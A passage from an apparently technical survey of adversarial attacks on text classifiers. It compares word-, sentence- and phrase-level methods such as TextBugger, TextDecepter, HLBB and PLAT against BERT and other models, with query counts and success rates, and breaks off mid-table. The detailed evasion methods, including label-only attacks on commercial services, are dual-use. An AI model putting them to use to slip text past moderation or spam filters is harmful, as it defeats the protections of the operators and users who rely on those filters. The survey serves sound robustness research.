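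When both attacks targeted BERT and used the same synonyms, this attack needed fewer queries and changed fewer words than TextFooler. On IMDB, it averaged 339 queries instead of 712 and changed 6.1% of the words instead of 8.6%, while both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. On Yelp, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% for TextFooler, and needed 319 queries instead of 461.

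It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the blocks. Lee and colleagues varied the block size only in a test on proteins, where amino acids take the place of words. Going from blocks of 2 to blocks of 80 raised the success rate from 94.6% to 100% and cut the queries needed to change the label from 186 to 57, but it also raised the share of changed positions from 3.5% to 25.1%. The final search reduced that share to 2.6% but took several hundred more queries. Block size is therefore a trade-off between queries and changes. The test does not show whether starting with the most important block helps.

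### Does ranking the sentences help?

Most MR reviews are a single sentence, which leaves TextBugger's sentence stage nothing to rank. Yet TextBugger's success rate on MR averaged 90% across the ten classifiers, against 63% for DeepWordBug. On IMDB the averages were 89% and 51%. Much of TextBugger's lead must therefore come from something other than sentence ranking. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from the edits, because DeepWordBug picks a misspelling at random while TextBugger tries five edits and keeps the best.

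Speed is a better argument for the sentence stage. At the median, TextBugger was about 3.5 times as fast as DeepWordBug on MR and about 7 times as fast on IMDB. The sentence stage may explain why its advantage was larger on IMDB's longer reviews, but TextBugger also stopped as soon as the label changed, while DeepWordBug edited a tenth of every review.

Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020), in *FastWordBug*, compared the two attacks more fairly by giving both the same misspellings and letting them change the same share of words. On 200 IMDB reviews, TextBugger cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 87.0% to 16.5%, and DeepWordBug cut it to 34.0%. Against an LSTM, TextBugger cut accuracy from 78.0% to 25.5%, and DeepWordBug cut it to 48.5%. TextBugger may have done better because its sentence stage led it to better words, or because the two attacks score words differently. It used only slightly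 fewer queries than DeepWordBug, 552 to 608 against the convolutional network and 570 to 571 against the LSTM.

Goodman and colleagues' own attack still ranks sentences but picks the words inside them by part of speech, which takes no queries. It reduced accuracy slightly further than TextBugger did, to 13.0% and 21.0%, with fewer than half the queries. In this test, the attacker could skip scoring the words, the step that used the most queries.

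TextFooler, which has no sentence stage, made an LSTM misclassify 99.7% of the IMDB reviews it had labelled correctly, by changing 5.1% of the words. Jin and colleagues compared this with 86.7% and 6.9% for TextBugger. Those figures match the ones Li and colleagues reported for the white-box version of TextBugger, which also has no sentence stage, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of ranking sentences.

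How much does any ranking help? When Jin and colleagues picked words at random and kept the share of changed words the same, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, found a much smaller effect when they let the random attack change as many words as it needed. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with synonyms from three sources:

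| Source of synonyms | Success rate: by deletion score / random order | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 33.7% / 29.9% | 6.9% / 8.2% | 189 / 61 |
| HowNet, a database of word meanings | 91.9% / 72.3% | 5.1% / 7.5% | 364 / 279 |
| WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms | 54.3% / 53.9% | 9.4% / 11.2% | 238 / 118 |

Ranking the words kept the number of edits low, but it raised the success rate substantially only with HowNet. A sentence stage can save only the queries used for ranking, and the difference between the two query figures roughly shows how many there are. Yoo and colleagues still recommend ranking words for long texts, because the more thorough searches they tested needed thousands of queries per review.

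No published experiment appears to have compared TextBugger with and without its sentence stage while keeping the word scores and edits the same. This gap is easy to overlook because the version in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, omits the sentence stage and ranks words by deleting each one from the whole text. Researchers who use it are therefore testing a different attack under the same name. The usual test collections may also be too easy to reveal a difference. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that simple rules for picking replacements without querying the classifier succeed on many texts, with about a tenth of the queries.

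Recent attacks have mostly continued to rank words directly. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most existing methods replace words in order of importance. It adds word scores from LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple, usually additive, model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that proposes replacements, but it still chooses where to put them by deleting each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn from the full document, which takes one query per token.

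## How are the decisive sentences found when the classifier reveals only a label?

TextBugger ranks sentences by how confidently the classifier labels them. If the classifier returns only labels, two sentences that it labels positive appear equally important, and a synonym that weakens the praise without changing the label appears to have no effect. TextDecepter (Saxena, 2020) gets more information from the labels by testing sentences and synonyms in shorter texts, whose label changes more easily. The attack explicitly assumes that the evidence for a label adds up across the text.

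### Sorting the sentences

The attacker first submits each sentence to the classifier on its own. Sentences that get the same label as the whole document form set A, and the rest form set B. In the four-sentence film review, whose sentences carry evidence of +3, +1, −1 and −1.5, the praise for the acting and photography goes into A, and the complaints about the plot and ending go into B.

TextBugger would discard B at this point, but TextDecepter uses it as a counterweight. Joined together, the sentences of B should get the opposite label, since each of them counts against the document's. The attacker then adds sentences from A to see which of them can switch the label back. A text made of B plus some sentences from A is an aggregate. The ranking works as follows:

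1. Add each sentence of A to B separately. If the result gets the document's label, that sentence has level 1.
2. Set the level-1 sentences aside and add the remaining ones in pairs. Both members of a successful pair have level 2.
3. Continue with groups of three, four and so on. Any sentences left over go into the last level.

| Test text | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and ending (set B) | −2.5 | negative |
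| B and acting | +0.5 | positive |
| B and photography | −1.5 | negative |

The acting sentence outweighs B by itself, so it goes into level 1. The photography sentence does not, and no sentence is left to pair it with, so it goes into level 2. The attacker has learned from labels alone that the praise for the acting is stronger than that for the photography.

If evidence is additive, the levels never rank a weaker sentence above a stronger one, because the stronger sentence could replace the weaker one in any successful group. But the levels are coarse, so a sentence with hardly any evidence still reaches level 2 if its partner nearly outweighs B on its own.

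The claim that B as a whole gets the opposite label also requires the constant b in the additive model to be close to zero. Suppose b is −1 and B contains two sentences with evidence of +0.8 each. Each scores −0.2 on its own, so the classifier labels it negative, but together they score +0.6. The attacker could detect this by submitting B once, but Saxena's procedure doesn't include that query.

### Testing a synonym

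Within the ranked sentences, TextDecepter orders the words by part of speech, which takes no queries. Adjectives, verbs and adverbs come before nouns, pronouns and prepositions, and adjectives come before adverbs. In "The movie was very bad", for example, "bad" carries the opinion and "very" only strengthens it. For each word, the attack looks up the nearest synonyms in a 65,000-word vocabulary and drops those that are a different part of speech or lower the computed similarity too far.

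It then keeps a synonym if the replacement changes the label of one of these texts, in order of preference:

1. the whole document
2. the sentence that contains the word, submitted on its own
3. an aggregate that contains that sentence.

If several synonyms do equally well, the attacker takes the one that keeps the text closest to the original.

Suppose a synonym for "superb" lowers the evidence of the acting sentence by 0.6:

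| Test text | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Acting sentence alone | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Whole review | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Aggregate of acting, plot and ending | +0.5 | −0.1 |

An attacker who tested only the sentence and the review would see no effect, because neither changes its label. The aggregate's label does change, which shows that the synonym weakens the praise. Lowd and Meek used a message barely classified as spam in the same way. In both cases, the attacker can conclude that a word will have the same effect in the text under attack only if the evidence is additive.

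A change in the label of the sentence alone is a stronger sign than a change in the label of the aggregate. To change the sentence's label, a synonym has to remove all 3.0 of its evidence, whereas the aggregate's label changes after a loss of just over 0.5 because the sentences from B have already cancelled the rest. The same is true of larger groups. TextDecepter tries a pair only if neither sentence alone could outweigh B, so B plus one of them still scores below zero. Adding the other sentence therefore gives a total smaller than that sentence's own evidence.

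In this short review, a synonym that changed the label of the sentence about the acting would also change the label of the whole review. In a long, mostly favourable review it might not, so the preference for such synonyms makes a difference there. The preference is also risky, because the classifier now labels the sentence as criticism, and a reader might see it that way too.

The aggregate shows only whether a drop exceeds 0.5, so the attack can fail. Suppose a second synonym for "superb" would lower the evidence by 1.0, the most that the example allows. Both synonyms change the aggregate's label, so the attacker can't tell which is stronger and picks the one closer in meaning, which may well be the weaker one. If it is, the review's score falls to +0.9. The best edit to the photography sentence then lowers it by another 0.8 to +0.1, so the label stays positive. With the stronger synonym,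 the two edits would have brought the score to −0.3.

Once the document's label has changed, the attacker restores every original word it can without making the attack fail. This helps because the attacker accepted most replacements on indirect evidence. It doesn't guarantee the smallest set of changes, since finding that set from labels alone could require trying every combination.

TextDecepter also depends on the document containing some sentences that oppose its overall label. If every sentence of a review is favourable, B is empty and each sentence reaches level 1 by itself. The ranking then can't show which sentence is strongest, and the aggregates are just the single sentences, so small steps again can't be detected.

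### Gaps in the published procedure

Saxena's pseudocode differs from the description in several places. In the description, the attack compares all synonyms for a word and prefers those that change the label of the document or the sentence. In the pseudocode, it goes through the synonyms from most to least similar, keeps the first one that passes any of the three tests, and replaces it only if a later synonym changes the whole document's label.

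Some lines of the pseudocode cannot be meant literally. When a synonym passes the sentence or aggregate test, the pseudocode replaces the working copy of the document with that sentence or aggregate. The loop that ranks the sentences never removes leftover sentences from its list, so it would run forever on the four-sentence review. The pseudocode also omits the final step of restoring words and doesn't specify which aggregate to use when a sentence belongs to several.

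In a one-sentence text, the sentence, the aggregate and the document are identical, so the attack as described keeps a synonym only if it immediately changes the document's label. It could therefore never change more than one word. Yet in one published example, a one-sentence review of *The Lion King*, "success" became "attainment" and "seems" became "transpires". The program that produced the results probably splits texts into pieces smaller than sentences, or follows a rule that the paper doesn't mention.

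### Results

Saxena attacked the same 1,000 examples and the same three classifiers that Jin and colleagues had used for TextFooler, plus Google's sentiment service:

| Classifier and texts | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 78.0% | 18.9% | 75.8% | 12.1% | 133 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 89.4% | 17.3% | 80.6% | 3.1% | 1,369 |
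| LSTM, MR | 80.7% | 18.9% | 76.6% | 12.2% | 123 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 90.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 2.8% | 1,918 |
| BERT, MR | 90.4% | 42.3% | 53.2% | 15.6% | 190 |
| BERT, IMDB | 88.3% | 30.9% | 65.0% | 2.1% | 1,720 |
| Google's service, MR | 76.4% | 16.6% | 78.3% | 11.8% | 127 |

In one IMDB example, the attack replaced "unbearable" with "terrible" to describe an actor, "terrible" with "spooky" to describe comic timing, and "cheap" with "miserly" to describe a comedy. BERT then labelled the review positive, although the critic still refused to recommend the film at the end. Human judges gave 100 attacked MR texts the same label as the originals in 92% or 93% of cases, depending on how strictly the attack matched parts of speech.

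Saxena also ran the attack on BERT without aggregates, keeping a synonym only if it changed the label of the whole text. BERT's accuracy after this attack was 63.2% on IMDB, compared with 30.9% when aggregates were used, and 75.0% on MR, compared with 42.4%. Saxena concludes that the aggregates are the most critical part of the method.

The comparison shows only that several small edits achieve more than a single one. Without aggregates, the attack can change just one word per document, because it discards every synonym that doesn't succeed immediately. On IMDB it changed 0.6% of the words, or about one word per review. The comparison doesn't show that aggregates choose edits better than another method would, and random edits were a strong alternative.

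### The cost of trying every group

In the worst case, the number of queries for ranking doubles with every additional sentence in A. This happens when B is so strong that it takes all the supporting sentences together to outweigh it. The attacker then has to try every group of supporting sentences, which takes 1,023 queries for ten sentences and more than a million for twenty.

The measured averages are far lower, at six to ten queries per word of text. IMDB reviews average only about a dozen sentences, some of which belong to B, and every level-1 sentence drops out of the later rounds. But a few reviews may need many more queries than the average, and a 50-sentence news article could need too many for the attack to be practical.

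An attacker who only wants a test text near the threshold doesn't need this search. They can add the supporting sentences to B one at a time, as FindWitness does with words. The label must change at some point, because the text ends up containing every sentence of the original document, and this takes at most one query per sentence. The query-intensive part of TextDecepter therefore serves to rank the sentences, and Saxena did not test how much that ranking contributes.

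### Working backwards from a misclassified text

Most later hard-label attacks gave up ranking sentences. The model for many of them is an attack known as HLBB, which Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, built in three stages:

1. Replace words at random positions with random synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the words.
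2. Restore original words one by one, as long as the label stays wrong. Start with those that bring the text closest to the original meaning.
3. Improve the result with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of misclassified versions, mixes their words at random and favours versions that are more similar to the original.

Suppose the random start weakens all four sentences of the film review as much as the example allows, lowering the score by 2.3, from +1.5 to −0.8. Restoring the ending sentence raises it to −0.6, and restoring the plot sentence raises it to −0.3. Restoring either of the other two would make the review positive again, so the attacker leaves those two edited. Undoing the unnecessary edits therefore leaves only the edits to the acting and photography sentences, which are decisive because every successful attack on this review needs both.

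Labels are more informative in this direction because, as Yu and colleagues point out, replacing a word often changes the label of a misclassified text but seldom changes that of an original text. An aggregate has the same advantage because it also lies near the threshold. However, TextDecepter reaches the threshold by leaving sentences out, so it has to assume that evidence is additive for its findings to apply to the full document. HLBB doesn't need this assumption because it always tests the full document.

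Against BERT on IMDB, HLBB cut accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% and changed 3.1% of the words. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, left accuracy at 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. The comparison somewhat favours HLBB, because TextFooler rejects edits below a fixed similarity, while HLBB tries to maximise similarity but sets no minimum.

HLBB's results also cast doubt on Saxena's explanation for TextDecepter's lower success rates. Against the LSTM on IMDB, TextDecepter reached 64.0% and TextFooler 99.7%, a gap Saxena attributes to the missing confidence scores. But HLBB reached 99.8% against an LSTM on IMDB with labels alone, and it changed 2.9% of the words, about as many as TextDecepter. The search method and HLBB's much larger number of queries must account for much of the gap.

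Maheshwary and colleagues also measured what each stage contributes. On IMDB, the random start left 20.1% of the words changed. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm brought it down to 3.1%.

### Better ways to restore words

Several attacks kept HLBB's random start and improved the later steps. TextHoaxer represents word replacements as shifts between word vectors and adjusts the shifts to make them fewer and smaller. LeapAttack samples replacements to estimate which direction leads back towards the original text.

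Yu and colleagues' TextHacker learns from its own queries. It keeps a table with a score for every position in the text and every synonym that could go there. If a replacement turns the text back into a correctly classified one, the position matters, and its score rises. If the text stays misclassified, the position's score falls and the new word's score rises. The attack then concentrates on restoring or replacing words at positions with low scores. With a limit of 2,000 queries per text, it did better than HLBB and TextHoaxer against BERT on IMDB:

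| Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 77.0% | 4.8% |
| TextHoaxer | 78.8% | 5.1% |
| TextHacker | 81.5% | 3.4% |

Without the table of scores, TextHacker's success rate was still 79.6%, but the share of words changed rose to 6.2%. Knowing which words matter made the edits smaller but hardly affected whether the attack succeeded. HLBB's success rate is much lower here than the 98.9% in its own paper. Yu and colleagues limited the queries and allowed four synonyms per word instead of 50.

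Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *HQA-Attack* that earlier attacks calculate the best order for restoring original words only once per round, although each restored word changes how much the others matter. Their attack recalculates the order after each word, then looks for closer synonyms for the words that remain changed. To save queries, it samples five synonyms, picks the best and uses a few of that word's own synonyms to estimate which direction to search next.

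Against BERT on IMDB with 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of the words, while HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack changed between 5.0% and 5.6%. All four reduced BERT's accuracy to 0.1%, because they share the random start that determines whether an attack succeeds. In a test on a convolutional network, the random start changed 31% of the words in IMDB reviews, and the full attack changed 3.3%. The attack changed 17.2% without the step that restores original words, but only 3.9% without the search for closer synonyms.

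### A return to sentences

A later attack, *TextLeak* (胡 and 占, 2024), returns to selecting sentences. Like TextBugger, it first discards every sentence whose own label differs from the document's. It then looks for a misclassified version of the document in which only the remaining sentences have changed.

The search has a coarse stage and a fine stage, named for the size of their random changes and not for sentences and words. In the coarse stage, the attacker makes three random misclassified versions of the text, restores as many original words as possible in each, and picks the starting version that led to the fewest changed words. In the fine stage, the attacker makes four variations of that starting version, altering up to 20% of the words that are open to change, and restores words again. The best of the seven results is the final text.

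胡 and 占 ran TextLeak and three earlier attacks on five collections of texts and three classifiers. The figures are averages:

| Attack | What guides the edits | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDecepter | Sentence levels and aggregates | 58.2% | 7.0% | 762 |
| HLBB | Genetic search from a random start | 98.1% | 8.3% | 7,006 |
| LeapAttack | Estimated directions from a random start | 98.2% | 7.0% | 2,648 |
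| TextLeak | Random starts within supporting sentences | 96.0% | 8.3% | 368 |

TextDecepter needed far fewer queries than HLBB or LeapAttack but failed on two texts in five. 胡 and 占 attribute these failures to its word ranking, because many words in a sentence share a part of speech and therefore a rank. They also cite one commercial service that limits users to 6,000 queries a day, fewer than HLBB needed for an average text.

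TextLeak's efficiency doesn't show that selecting sentences helps, because TextLeak also makes only seven attempts at a solution, whereas HLBB runs up to 100 rounds with a population of 30 versions. 胡 and 占 report no test without the sentence filter. They justify the filter by saying that only sentences with the document's label contribute to the prediction. That is a stronger claim than the additive model makes, since in that model making the complaints in a favourable review harsher also lowers its score. The filter would still do no harm in the four-sentence example, because editing the two favourable sentences is enough.

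### Fewer queries, more damage

A random start is cheap, and most of the queries go into repairing the text. With too few queries, the attack still succeeds by the classifier's label but leaves a text that readers may judge differently. Three groups of researchers asked people to label IMDB reviews that HLBB had edited to fool BERT:

| Test | Query limit | Words changed | Original label according to human readers |
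|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | None stated | 3.1% | 96% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 5.6% | 84.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 700 | 19.9% | 64.4% |

The volunteers in Liu and colleagues' test labelled 93.6% of the unedited reviews correctly, so the edits lowered their accuracy by about nine percentage points. The query limit cannot explain the whole pattern. In Guo and colleagues' tests, HLBB still changed 18.8% of the words with 1,000 queries, so they probably ran it with different settings. But across the three tests, readers agreed with the original label less often when the attack had changed more words.

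The attacks damage short texts more. Guo and colleagues allowed 100 queries for each MR review, and each hard-label attack they tested made BERT misclassify 93.6% of the reviews it had originally labeled correctly. Volunteers gave the original label to only 63% to 70% of the edited reviews, depending on the attack. About a third of these apparent successes may therefore be reviews whose original label is no longer correct.

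Guo and colleagues' own attack, LBA, did best in this test. It also starts randomly, but at each step it proposes a synonym at a random position among the words already changed, and it can return to earlier positions rather than fixing its choices one at a time. Before spending a query, it scores the proposal by how often changes at that position have produced a wrong label so far, and by the similarity and fluency of the text. It usually submits proposals that score well, but occasionally submits a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

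With 400 queries against BERT on IMDB, LBA changed 4.2% of the words, while the other hard-label attacks changed 14% to 23%. Its success rate was 87.3%, compared with 40.3% for TextFooler, which used the same number of queries and had access to confidence scores. With 1,000 queries, the success rates were 93.3% for LBA and 75.0% for TextFooler, and LBA changed fewer words (3.7% against 5.4%). Hiding the confidence scores is therefore a weak defence, at least for a service that allows a few hundred queries per text.

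### Starting from the original again

Some recent attacks skip the random start and look for important words in the original text, as TextDecepter did with sentences. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object that random starts need many queries and that a bad start limits the success of the whole attack. They use LIME to estimate each word's importance from labels alone, then search for a combination of replacements, keeping several promising versions at each step.

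Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PivotAttack* that attacks of this kind go wrong by scoring each word independently. They look for a pivot set, a small group of words that should nearly always preserve the classifier's label when the attacker keeps them and hides other words at random. The attack builds the set one word at a time and uses its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. In one MR example, keeping "great" was not enough to preserve the label, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The attacker then replaces the words in the set with synonyms.

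With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack overturned 47.5% of BERT's correct labels on MR, compared with 38.5% for TextHacker and 36.6% for HLBB. On the longer Yelp reviews it overturned 9.7%, and no other attack did better. Guo and colleagues report a much higher rate of 97.1% for hard-label attacks on Yelp with 200 queries, probably because those attacks changed more words. Successful attacks changed 8% to 34% of the words in their test, compared with 1% to 3.4% in Liang and colleagues' test.

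Choosing words carefully improved PivotAttack's success rate only moderately. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words, the rate against an LSTM fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR.

Different searches succeed on different texts, so an attacker can combine them. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, run three hard-label attacks in a fixed order, each starting again from the original text with the remaining queries. To choose the three, they search through orderings of seven existing attacks for a good balance between success rate and words changed, using 100 MR reviews and their own BERT model. They then use the same sequence against other classifiers and datasets, and report that it beats both single attacks and hand-built combinations. A weaker attack can be worth including if it succeeds on texts that the stronger ones miss.

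The seven attacks, which include TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker, HQA-Attack and LimeAttack, all search for words without ranking sentences first. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) criticises existing hard-label attacks for replacing only individual words and proposes rewriting whole sentences instead.

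## What changes when whole phrases or sentences are rewritten?

Paraphrases give an attacker many more versions of a text to try than synonyms do, but their effects on the classifier and the reader are harder to predict. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) combined the two in an attack that paraphrases sentences and then replaces words. They also studied how well an attacker can do by choosing one edit at a time when the edits' effects on the classifier are not exactly additive.

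### Sentences first, then words

The joint attack runs as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences and generate up to 15 paraphrases of each with a pretrained model. Discard those whose computed similarity to the original is too low.
2. Try every remaining paraphrase in the full document and keep the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.
3. Repeat step 2 until that confidence exceeds 0.7 or the attack has rewritten its permitted share of sentences (20% in news articles and reviews, 60% in emails).
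4. If the confidence is still too low, find the five words to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, try combinations of replacements for them, and keep the best. Repeat until the confidence exceeds 0.7 or the attack has replaced 20% of the words.

Step 4 requires white-box access because it uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each word's vector changes. The sentence stage needs only confidence scores. Lei, Wu and colleagues don't use gradients there because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words, so a gradient calculated beforehand may apply to the wrong position.

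TextBugger ranks the sentences of a 12-sentence review with 12 queries. A single round of step 2 can take 180 queries, but it measures the effect of an actual edit in context. The word stage then searches the whole document, including sentences the attack has not paraphrased.

### A hard problem and an additive shortcut

With 15 paraphrases for each of 12 sentences, a review has about 280 trillion possible versions. Lei, Wu and colleagues describe the attacker's task as choosing a set S of at most m parts to edit. The attacker wants the set with the largest f(S), which is the highest confidence in the wrong label that the attacker can reach by editing only parts in S.

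They prove that this problem is NP-hard in general. As in Lowd and Meek's proof about spam filters, the hard part is choosing numbers that add up to a given total. Here each word contributes its number if the attacker keeps it and zero if the attacker replaces it.

The problem becomes easy if the attacker approximates the classifier by a straight line around the original text. Let vᵢ be the vector of word i, v′ᵢ the vector of its replacement, and gᵢ the gradient at that position. Then

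C(v′) ≈ C(v) + g₁·(v′₁ − v₁) + … + gₙ·(v′ₙ − vₙ),

where C is the confidence in the wrong label. Each word has its own term, which doesn't depend on the other words. The attacker finds the best replacement for each word separately and makes the m replacements with the largest terms. This is the additive model again, with these terms in place of the drops.

The approximation holds only for small changes, and the vectors of two synonyms may lie far apart. Lei, Wu and colleagues tested it against two other searches on a convolutional network, replacing up to 20% of the words and paraphrasing no sentences. These are the success rates:

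| Texts | Additive approximation | Best single word at each step | Five sensitive words at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The poor results in the first column don't prove that words interact, because the approximation could also fail by misjudging the effect of each word on its own. The comparison between the other two columns is also flawed. The network randomly switched off 5% of its units during the test, and this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement. Lei, Wu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why changing five words at a time worked better.

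### Diminishing returns

A weaker assumption than additivity is that an edit helps less the more edits the attacker has already made. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. For any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any part i outside Y,

f(X with i) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with i) − f(Y).

Suppose a review praises the cast in one sentence, the camerawork in another and both in a third. Rewriting these sentences lowers the review's score by the following amounts:

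| Rewritten sentences | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 |
| Cast | 0.9 |
| Camerawork | 0.9 |
| Both and cast | 1.4 |
| Both and camerawork | 1.4 |
| Cast and camerawork | 1.8 |
| All three | 1.8 |

Rewriting the cast sentence lowers the score by 0.9 if it is the only edit, but by 0.4 if the attacker has already rewritten the sentence about both.

A greedy attacker, who always makes the edit that helps most at that moment, starts with the sentence about both and achieves a drop of 1.4 with two edits. The best pair achieves 1.8. For submodular functions that never decrease as the set grows, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Here it achieves 78%. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the label changes. If the review's margin is 1.5, the greedy attacker's two edits fail, while the best pair would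 succeed.

When evidence is additive, an edit helps equally at every stage, so the greedy choice is the best one. This is no longer guaranteed if an edit helps more after other edits have been made. For example, the filter described earlier flags a comment if any sentence is abusive. If two sentences are abusive, disguising only one has no effect, so a greedy attacker would have no reason to start with either, even though disguising both would change the label.

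Lei, Wu and colleagues prove diminishing returns for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network, which passes filters over short windows of words, keeps each filter's highest value and takes a weighted sum of these values. Suppose a filter's highest value is 2. An edit that raises one window to 3 adds 1. An edit that raises a different window to 4 adds 2 on its own, but only 1 if the other edit came first. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, no output weight is negative, and no replacement lowers any filter's value.

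The other is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a hidden state after each. The theorem covers only networks whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that flattens out as its input grows, but the LSTM in the experiments had 512 hidden units. The theorems give a reason to expect diminishing returns in some networks, but they don't guarantee them in the ones Lei, Wu and colleagues attacked.

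The effect of replacing several words isn't always the sum of their individual effects. Yang, Liu and colleagues report in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* that replacing the three highest-ranked words sometimes fails when replacing only the first and third would succeed. In those cases, the second replacement must weaken the effect of the other two, although it looked helpful by itself. Their attack keeps the best combination found so far and tests each remaining word together with it.

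### What the paraphrases add

The joint attack lowered accuracy sharply in all six of Lei, Wu and colleagues' tests. They compared it with an earlier greedy attack that replaces only words, using the same set of replacements:

| Classifier and texts | Original accuracy | After joint attack (up to 20% of words) | After word-only attack (up to 50% of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, news | 93.1% | 35.4% | 70.5% |
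| LSTM, news | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Convolutional network, emails | 99.1% | 48.6% | 63.5% |
| LSTM, emails | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Convolutional network, Yelp | 93.6% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

The exception is the LSTM on Yelp, where the word-only attack did slightly better. The paper that proposed that attack reported an even lower accuracy of 24.0%, but it allowed the attack to replace two and a half times as many words.

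Paraphrasing helped most when the attacker could replace few words. On Yelp, replacing up to 10% of the words changed the LSTM's label for only about 5% of the reviews. When the attacker could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences, the figure rose to almost 60%. Paraphrases are therefore effective, but this doesn't show that they are more efficient than synonyms, because an attacker who rewrites more than half of the sentences changes far more of the text.

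Some of the paraphrases are harmless. In a favourable review of a dog groomer, "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" became "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below", which changed the LSTM's label from positive to negative. Five people labelled a sample of 60 texts, half of them attacked. Their majority label was as accurate for attacked emails and reviews as for the originals (80% for emails and 100% for reviews), but for news its accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between real and fake. With so few texts, that fall may amount to only two articles.

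### Replacing a phrase

Replacing the words of a fixed expression one at a time often produces nonsense, as when "high school" becomes "tall school". Yang and colleagues therefore check whether two neighbouring words have a synonym as a pair, such as "secondary school", before looking for synonyms of each word.

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, extend this to phrases of varying length. Their attack, PLAT, has five steps:

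1. Parse the text into grammatical phrases and keep the shorter ones as candidates.
2. Hide each phrase in the full text and measure how far the confidence in the original label falls. Start with the phrase that causes the largest fall.
3. Put a blank in place of the phrase and have BART, a language model that can fill gaps, propose 5,000 fillings.
4. Discard every filling that is less typical of the original class than of another class.
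5. Keep the filling that lowers the confidence most, and continue with the next phrase until the label changes.

For step 4, Lei, Cao and colleagues train a language model to estimate how likely a filling is in texts of each class. When PLAT attacks a positive review, it keeps only fillings that the language model estimates to be at least as likely in positive reviews as in negative ones. Among these, it looks for fillings that make the classifier less confident that the review is positive.

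On Yelp, PLAT changed 98.4% of BERT's correct labels, compared with 94.5% for TextFooler. On AG news items the gap was much larger, 95.7% against 65.5%. PLAT edited more of the text in both cases. When Lei, Cao and colleagues switched from phrases to single words on Yelp, the amount of editing fell by nearly half, but the texts became less fluent. Their perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, rose from 56.8 to 92.8, compared with 51.5 for the original reviews.

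Replacing whole phrases also worked against a defence designed for word replacements. Against a BERT model trained with that defence, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell to 64.2%, while PLAT's was 99.2%. PLAT's weakness is that it needs many queries, because step 5 tests every filling that survives the filter. This can mean thousands of queries for a single phrase, although the success rate levelled off at about 500 fillings.

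### Rewriting and rolling back

PLAT keeps whichever filling misleads the classifier most, so it can't use an edit that helps only in combination with a later one. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2022), in *R&R*, allow such edits. Their attack, whose name stands for "rewrite and rollback", gives each version u of a text x the score

5·min(1 − ppl(u)/ppl(x), 0) + 20·min(sim(u, x) − 0.95, 0) + 2·min(log p_wrong(u) − log p_right(u), 0).

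The three terms penalise a text if it is less fluent than the original, if its computed similarity to the original is below 0.95, and if the classifier still labels it correctly. Here ppl is perplexity, and p_right and p_wrong are the classifier's confidence in the correct class and in the most likely wrong class. A text that avoids all three penalties scores zero, the maximum.

Suppose a version has a perplexity 20% above the original's, a similarity of 0.93, and confidences of 0.6 for the right class and 0.4 for the wrong one. The penalties are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the score is −2.2.

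The attack hides three consecutive words, chosen at random, and fills the gap with two, three or four words that BERT suggests. If the new version scores higher, the attack keeps it. If it scores lower by an amount d, the attack still keeps it with probability e^(−d), so a version that scores −2.7 instead of −2.2 has a 61% chance of being kept. After every ten rewrites, a rollback step restores original words wherever the classifier still gives the wrong label without the edit. In tests on two collections, sometimes keeping lower-scoring versions worked better than accepting only improvements, and regular rollbacks worked better than none or a single one at the end.

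Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was above 0.95. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Texts | TextFooler | CLARE | R&R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG news items | 16.8% | 28.8% | 54.1% |
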